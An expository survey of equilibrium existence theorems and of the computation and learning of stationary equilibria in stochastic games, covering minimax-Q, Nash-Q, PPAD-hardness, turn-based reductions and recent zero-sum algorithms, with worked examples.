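The results in the table assume discounting, bounded payoffs and measurable policies. If players have infinitely many actions, payoffs and transitions must also vary continuously with the actions, and the type of continuity required differs between theorems.

| States | Additional conditions | What exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Two players, zero-sum, finitely many actions | Stationary equilibrium with unique values | Shapley |
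| Finite | None | Stationary equilibrium | Fink; Takahashi |
| Countable | None | Stationary equilibrium | Federgruen |
| Uncountable | Deterministic transitions only | Possibly not even a stationary ε-equilibrium | Levy |
| Uncountable | Absolutely continuous transitions | Stationary ε-equilibrium, but not always an exact one | Nowak; Levy and McLennan |
| Uncountable | Transitions independent of the state, atomless; finitely many actions | Stationary equilibrium | Parthasarathy and Sinha |
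| Uncountable | Mixtures of finitely many fixed distributions | Stationary equilibrium | Nowak |
| Uncountable | Atomless noise that the previous stage does not directly affect | Stationary equilibrium | Duggan |
| Uncountable | Decomposable coarser transition kernel | Stationary equilibrium | He and Sun |
| Uncountable | Additive payoffs and absolutely continuous additive transitions | Stationary equilibrium | Nowak |
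| Uncountable | Complementarities, smoothness and diagonal dominance | Pure stationary equilibrium that increases with the state | Curtat |
| Uncountable | Complementarities and a permanent worst state | Highest and lowest pure stationary equilibria | Balbus and colleagues |
| Uncountable | Smoothness and weak interaction | Stationary equilibrium | Horst |
| Uncountable | Shared resource, identical concave payoffs | Pure stationary equilibrium | Dutta and Sundaram |

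## Computing and learning stationary equilibria, 1994 to 2026

Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but the 1964 proofs give no procedure for finding one, and value iteration can fail outside single-player and zero-sum games. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have designed algorithms to learn equilibria from experience. More recently, they have studied how hard it is for any algorithm to find them.

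### A one-stage equilibrium in place of the maximum

Value iteration requires the payoffs and transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced for single decision-makers in 1989, needs only experience of play. The player keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth in each state. After choosing a in state s, receiving the payoff u and arriving in state s′, the player changes the estimate to

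(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [u + β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is a noisy sample of the right side of the best-reply recursion, and small steps average out the noise.

Michael Littman adapted the method to two-player zero-sum games in 1994. His algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates a value for each joint action, so each state has a payoff table. It uses the minimax value of the next state's table instead of the maximum. In the game of sides, for example, suppose the current estimates are 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so the table's value is 1/2. With β = 1/2 and α = 0.1, another match produces the sample 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25 and raises its entry from 1 to 1.025, closer to the correct value of 4/3.

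Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax-Q converges to Shapley's values if the players keep trying every joint action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. As in Shapley's proof, the value of a table changes by no more than the largest change in its entries, so on average each update moves the estimates towards the output of a contraction.

Littman tested minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning on a simplified soccer game, then trained opponents to exploit the learned policies. The minimax-Q policies still won over a third of their games against these opponents, while the Q-learning policies, which never randomised, lost every game.

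Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended the idea to general payoffs with Nash-Q, which they presented in full in 2003. Each player observes everyone's payoffs and keeps a table for every player. The tables' entries for the next state together estimate its auxiliary one-stage game, and the update uses a Nash equilibrium payoff of that estimated game.

Their convergence theorem requires every one-stage game that arises during learning to satisfy the same one of two conditions:

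- some joint action gives every player the highest payoff in that player's table;
- the game has an equilibrium in which a player who keeps to it never loses if others deviate.

The updates must use the payoffs from that joint action or equilibrium. Under either condition, changing the table entries by at most d changes these payoffs by at most d, so the contraction argument applies again.

The shared-resource game shows how restrictive this is. If the players estimate that Rich is worth more than 2.5, mutual restraint gives both players their highest payoff, so the first condition holds. If the estimate is below 2.5, mutual taking satisfies the second condition, because each player would gain if the other switched to restraint. Neither condition holds on both sides of 2.5, so the theorem doesn't apply if the estimates can cross that point. In Hu and Wellman's experiments with two small grid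 games, learning often reached an equilibrium even though the conditions failed, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

### Two players who each control one state

In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Littman published a game in which this approach fails no matter how the algorithm chooses among equilibria. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2. The mover either keeps play in the current state or sends it to the other. The discount factor β is 3/4.

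| State | Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, state 2 is worth 12 to player 1, who therefore sends. If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets 3 each time, so player 2 sends play back to collect it again. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing from state 2 and prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, state 1 is worth nothing to player 2, who also keeps. These replies form a cycle, and each is strictly better than the alternative, so both players must randomise in a stationary equilibrium.

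Player 1 gets 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 from always keeping. To make sending equally good, state 2 must be worth 16/3 to player 1, since 3/4 × 16/3 = 4. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 7(1 − q) + 3q to player 1, so q = 5/12. Similarly, state 1 must be worth 16/3 to player 2. If player 1 sends with probability p, it is worth 4(1 − p) + 6p, so p = 2/3. This is the only stationary equilibrium, and the actions have these values:

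| | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Send in state 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Keep in state 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Send in state 2 | 3 | 4 |

A learner who knew all eight action values exactly could tell that the mover is indifferent in each state, but not that the probabilities are 2/3 and 5/12. No rule that chooses actions from these values alone can find the probabilities in general, because different games can have the same values. If the payoffs in the four rows of the first table are instead (1, 1/4), (1/4, 3), (13/4, 1) and (0, 1/4), the eight action values are the same, but both players send with probability 1/2 in the only stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has such a counterpart.

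Solving the game backwards from a final stage doesn't lead to the stationary equilibrium either. The best actions settle into a cycle of five stages, which in order of play is:

| Stage of the cycle | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

Repeating this cycle forever passes the one-step deviation test at every stage, so it is a Markov perfect equilibrium whose policies depend on the stage number. The mover always expects more than the payoff of 4 that the mover gets in the stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed such cyclic equilibria as a more natural target for value iteration in games with general payoffs.

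### The complexity class PPAD

These failures leave open whether some other algorithm could find stationary equilibria efficiently. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. The best-known class of hard problems, the NP-complete problems, consists of yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't suit equilibria well, because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

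Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 as a class of search problems in which an argument about paths in a network guarantees a solution. If each point in a finite network of one-way arrows has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or the start of another. A solution must exist because a path in a finite network has to end somewhere. But the input is only a short program that computes the arrows at any given point. If the points have names of 100 bits, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and following the path could take far too long. The curves that Herings and Peeters used to count equilibria have a similar structure, since one of them leads from a known starting point to an equilibrium.

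A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

Two groups proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete. A stochastic game with one state includes this problem, so finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard. In 2022, Xiaotie Deng and colleagues, in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, proved that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is in PPAD. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved the same independently. The problem is therefore not much harder than the one-shot problem, even though the payoffs are no longer linear in each player's own probabilities.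 Proofs of membership in PPAD encode a fixed-point map like those of 1964 as a search along paths.

### Hardness when players take turns

One-shot games are hard to solve because players move simultaneously. If only one player moves in each state, every auxiliary game is trivial, since that player just picks the best action. Turn-based games are easy to solve for two players with opposite interests and a fixed discount factor, but trivial auxiliary games do not guarantee that other turn-based games are easy.

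Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved that computing stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard when the number of players can grow with the game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang then proved the same for two players. As Hansen and Nie explain, both results hold with a discount factor of β = 1/2 and some small fixed approximation error ε. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from extreme patience or a demand for high precision.

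Daskalakis and colleagues also studied coarse correlated equilibria. In a one-shot game, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player their own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Linear programming can find one in polynomial time, so this relaxation of Nash equilibrium is easy to compute in one-shot games.

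Stationary equilibria remain hard to find even when a mediator can correlate the players' actions. In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so the mediator has nothing to correlate. Any stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium and just as hard to find.

Allowing policies to vary by stage removes the difficulty. Suppose that β = 1/2 and that payoffs, normalised by 1 − β, lie between 0 and 1. If the players solve a turn-based game backwards from stage 11, with one maximisation per state and stage, and play arbitrarily afterwards, no player can gain more than 0.0005 by deviating, measured from the start of the game. Finding a stationary profile with the same guarantee is PPAD-hard.

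With simultaneous moves, players can do the same with coarse correlated equilibria by solving a linear program for each state and stage. The tables become too large with many players, since 20 players with two actions each have over a million joint actions. Daskalakis and colleagues gave a learning algorithm that avoids this growth and finds approximate coarse correlated equilibria in Markov policies that vary by stage. Its running time and the experience it needs are polynomial in the number of players.

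Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, study equilibria in which a mediator reveals each recommendation only when a player has to act on it. They compute the best such equilibrium efficiently, up to machine precision, in games where two players take turns. Their definition allows recommendations to depend on more than the current state.

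These results weaken the case for using stationary policies as a simplification. Finding an equilibrium in stationary policies can be much harder than finding one in policies that vary by stage, even though a stationary policy takes fewer numbers to describe.

### How a game can compute

Hansen and Nie simplified the hardness proof in October 2025 and gave an explicit value for ε. They proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for any ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when normalised payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This holds for β = 1/2, two players who strictly alternate turns, and at most two actions in each state.

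The reduction starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits whose nodes take the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". The circuit may contain loops, so one can't simply compute the values in order. In the game, each node becomes a state whose owner chooses 0 or 1. If the owner chooses 1 with probability at most 0.049, the node has the value 0. If the probability is at least 0.931, the node has the value 1. Otherwise, the node is undetermined.

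The payoffs must make the players obey the circuit's gates. Consider a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Player 1 owns the output state and player 2 owns the input state:

- If player 1 chooses 0, play moves to the input state, where player 1 receives 1 if player 2 chooses 1. This is worth a quarter of the probability that player 2 chooses 1, plus at most 1/12 from later stages.
- If player 1 chooses 1, player 1 receives a fixed payoff at the next stage and nothing afterwards. A fixed payoff of 0.65 makes this worth about 0.163.

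If the input is 1, choosing 0 is worth at least 0.232, so player 1 chooses 0. If the input is 0, choosing 0 is worth at most 0.096, so player 1 chooses 1. The margins are wide enough that in any ε-equilibrium player 1's probability falls in the correct range.

An OR gate works similarly, with a coin toss deciding which of two input states comes next. The third kind of gate, PURIFY, has one input and two outputs. Both outputs must copy a clear input, and at least one output must be clear even if the input isn't. Hansen and Nie use two states with different fixed payoffs. One switches from 0 to 1 somewhere between input probabilities of 0.049 and 0.49, and the other somewhere between 0.49 and 0.931, so no input can leave both undetermined. Levy's sign game uses the same idea.

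Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete when the nodes form two groups and every gate leads from one group to the other. Hansen and Nie assign one group to each player, so their reduction needs only two players. Any stationary ε-equilibrium of the resulting game gives a solution to the circuit.

### Finding the values first

Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD. Together with the hardness result, this makes the problem PPAD-complete.

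They use Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis's theorem that a search problem is in PPAD if it reduces to finding a fixed point of a map built from additions, subtractions, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. Takahashi's map doesn't have this form, because it multiplies an unknown probability by an unknown continuation value.

With two players, they can leave out the probabilities and define their map on the continuation values alone. In each state, the mover's new value is the highest value among the mover's actions. The other player's new value can be any number between the lowest and highest values that the mover's best actions would give that player. At a fixed point, some mixture of the mover's best actions gives the other player exactly the fixed-point value, and linear programming finds that mixture.

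In the 2005 game, player 1 is indifferent between the two actions in state 1, which are worth 4 and 6 to player 2. The map therefore allows any value from 4 to 6 for player 2. At the fixed point this value is 16/3, so player 1 chooses the action worth 6 to player 2 with probability p, where 4(1 − p) + 6p = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3. Finding this probability requires the value of the state as well as the action values.

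If the payoffs, transition probabilities and β are rational numbers, a two-player turn-based game has an equilibrium in rational numbers, which a computer can represent exactly. Hansen and Nie note that Lemke's algorithm, a classical method for two-player one-shot games, could in principle find such an equilibrium. They leave open whether such an algorithm would work well in practice.

### Three players and irrational probabilities

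With three players, a mover's mixture must give both other players the right values at once, and the two intervals are no longer enough. Hansen and Nie construct turn-based games with rational payoffs in which the only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

A version with simpler numbers works the same way. Three players take turns in a circle, each choosing to stop or continue, with β = 1/2. The game ends when a player stops. That player receives 1, the player who moved just before receives 4, and the third receives nothing.

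A player who stops on their own turn gets 1. If they continue and the next player stops, they get 4 one stage later, which is worth 2 now. If the next player also continues and the third stops, the first player gets nothing. Each player therefore most prefers that the next player stop, but would rather stop than leave it to the third player.

No player can follow a pure policy in equilibrium. If player 1 always stops, player 3 continues and player 2 stops, but then player 1 should continue. If player 1 always continues, player 3 stops and player 2 continues, but then player 1 should stop.

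All three players must therefore be indifferent, which makes each player's turn worth exactly 1 to that player. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i continues. For player 1,

1 = 2(1 − x₂) + x₂x₃/8,

where the last term covers the case in which everyone continues and the turn returns to player 1 three stages later. This gives x₂ = 8/(16 − x₃), and the same relation holds around the circle. The function 8/(16 − x) is a contraction on the interval from 0 to 1, so all three probabilities equal its fixed point,

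x = 8 − 2√14 ≈ 0.517.

A computer can approximate this number but can't write it as a fraction. Problems in PPAD must have solutions of finite length, so computing exact equilibria of such games is not in PPAD.

Hansen and Nie use games of this kind to show that the exact problem with four players is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. The two can be very close. For example, √99 + √101 is less than 20 by only about 0.00025. With many terms, the difference could be so small that detecting it would take an enormous number of digits, and nobody knows how to rule this out. Whether the square-root-sum problem is even in NP is a long-standing open question.

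In their construction, the fourth player chooses between a fixed payoff and a lottery over three-player games, each with a different square root in its equilibrium. They adjust the lottery so that it is better than the fixed payoff exactly when the sum of the roots exceeds the whole number. Anyone who can compute an equilibrium can therefore solve the square-root-sum problem by checking the fourth player's choice. The exact complexity of turn-based games with three or more players remains open.

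Approximation avoids this problem. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) shows how to verify approximate equilibria in turn-based games with payoffs only when play ends. For a proposed stationary profile, the method computes an upper bound on what each player could get by deviating and a lower bound on what the profile gives that player. The profile passes if the bounds differ by at most ε. The calculation takes polynomial time, but the profile must be supplied.

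PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, and games with more structure can be easier. Barakat and colleagues study potential games, in which each player's gain from changing their own policy equals the change in a single function of all the policies. Players who repeatedly adjust their policies in the direction that raises their own payoffs fastest therefore also increase this function. If they know the slopes of their payoffs exactly, they reach an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If they have to estimate the slopes from their own play, the amount of play they need grows like 1/ε⁵. These guarantees also cover payoffs that depend on the whole pattern of visits.

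### Zero-sum games in late 2026

For two players with opposite interests, value iteration is efficient when the discount factor β is fixed, but not when β is part of the input. Writing down β = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 50 binary digits, but the contraction bound requires more than 2⁵⁰ rounds to cut the error by a factor of 1,000.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) largely removes this dependence on β. Its algorithm approximates fixed points of maps that, like Shapley's operator, shrink the largest gap between corresponding entries of two lists of numbers. "Quasipolynomial" means that the number of steps for an input of length L is about 2 to some fixed power of log L, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ᴸ. Exact values can be irrational when players move simultaneously, and Hansen and Nie note that computing exact optimal policies is also at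 least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

For turn-based games, the standard test case is the simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. One player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it, while chance decides the move in some states. Optimal policies are pure and stationary, so either player can prove a claim about the winning probability by presenting such a policy. This places the problem in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems with short proofs for "yes" answers and for "no" answers, respectively. But Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025) point out in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* that the standard methods could take exponential time.

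Gurvich and Miltersen proved in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) that solving simple stochastic games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving turn-based games with long-run average payoffs. Daniel Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to discounted games in 2009. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would therefore give one for all of them.

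As late as July 2026, researchers were still refining algorithms much slower than quasipolynomial ones, as in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026). On 25 September 2026, OpenAI released a quasipolynomial algorithm for games with long-run average payoffs and no random moves. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites this algorithm and shows that knowing the values of such a game doesn't make optimal policies any easier to find. In discounted games, by contrast, any action that attains the maximum or minimum in Shapley's equation is optimal.

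OpenAI's algorithm of 5 October handles games with random moves. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) report in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that, on an input of L bits, the number of steps it takes is about 2 raised to the power of a constant times (log L)². If that constant were 1, an input of 1,024 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential method.

Lu and colleagues then found a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of random states, building on a construction that OpenAI had used for linear programming. The algorithm removes the random states one at a time, replacing each with a permanent state worth an unknown value x. The solution of this simpler game implies a value for the original random state, and exactly one x equals the value it implies. The algorithm solves the simpler game without knowing x. Whenever it has to compare two quantities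 that depend on x, it finds the number at which they are equal and solves the simpler game again with x set to that number, which shows whether the true x is larger or smaller. Each random state roughly squares the running time, so the method is practical only if there are very few.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported on 28 November that a polynomial-time algorithm without that restriction now finds optimal policies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which include simple stochastic games.
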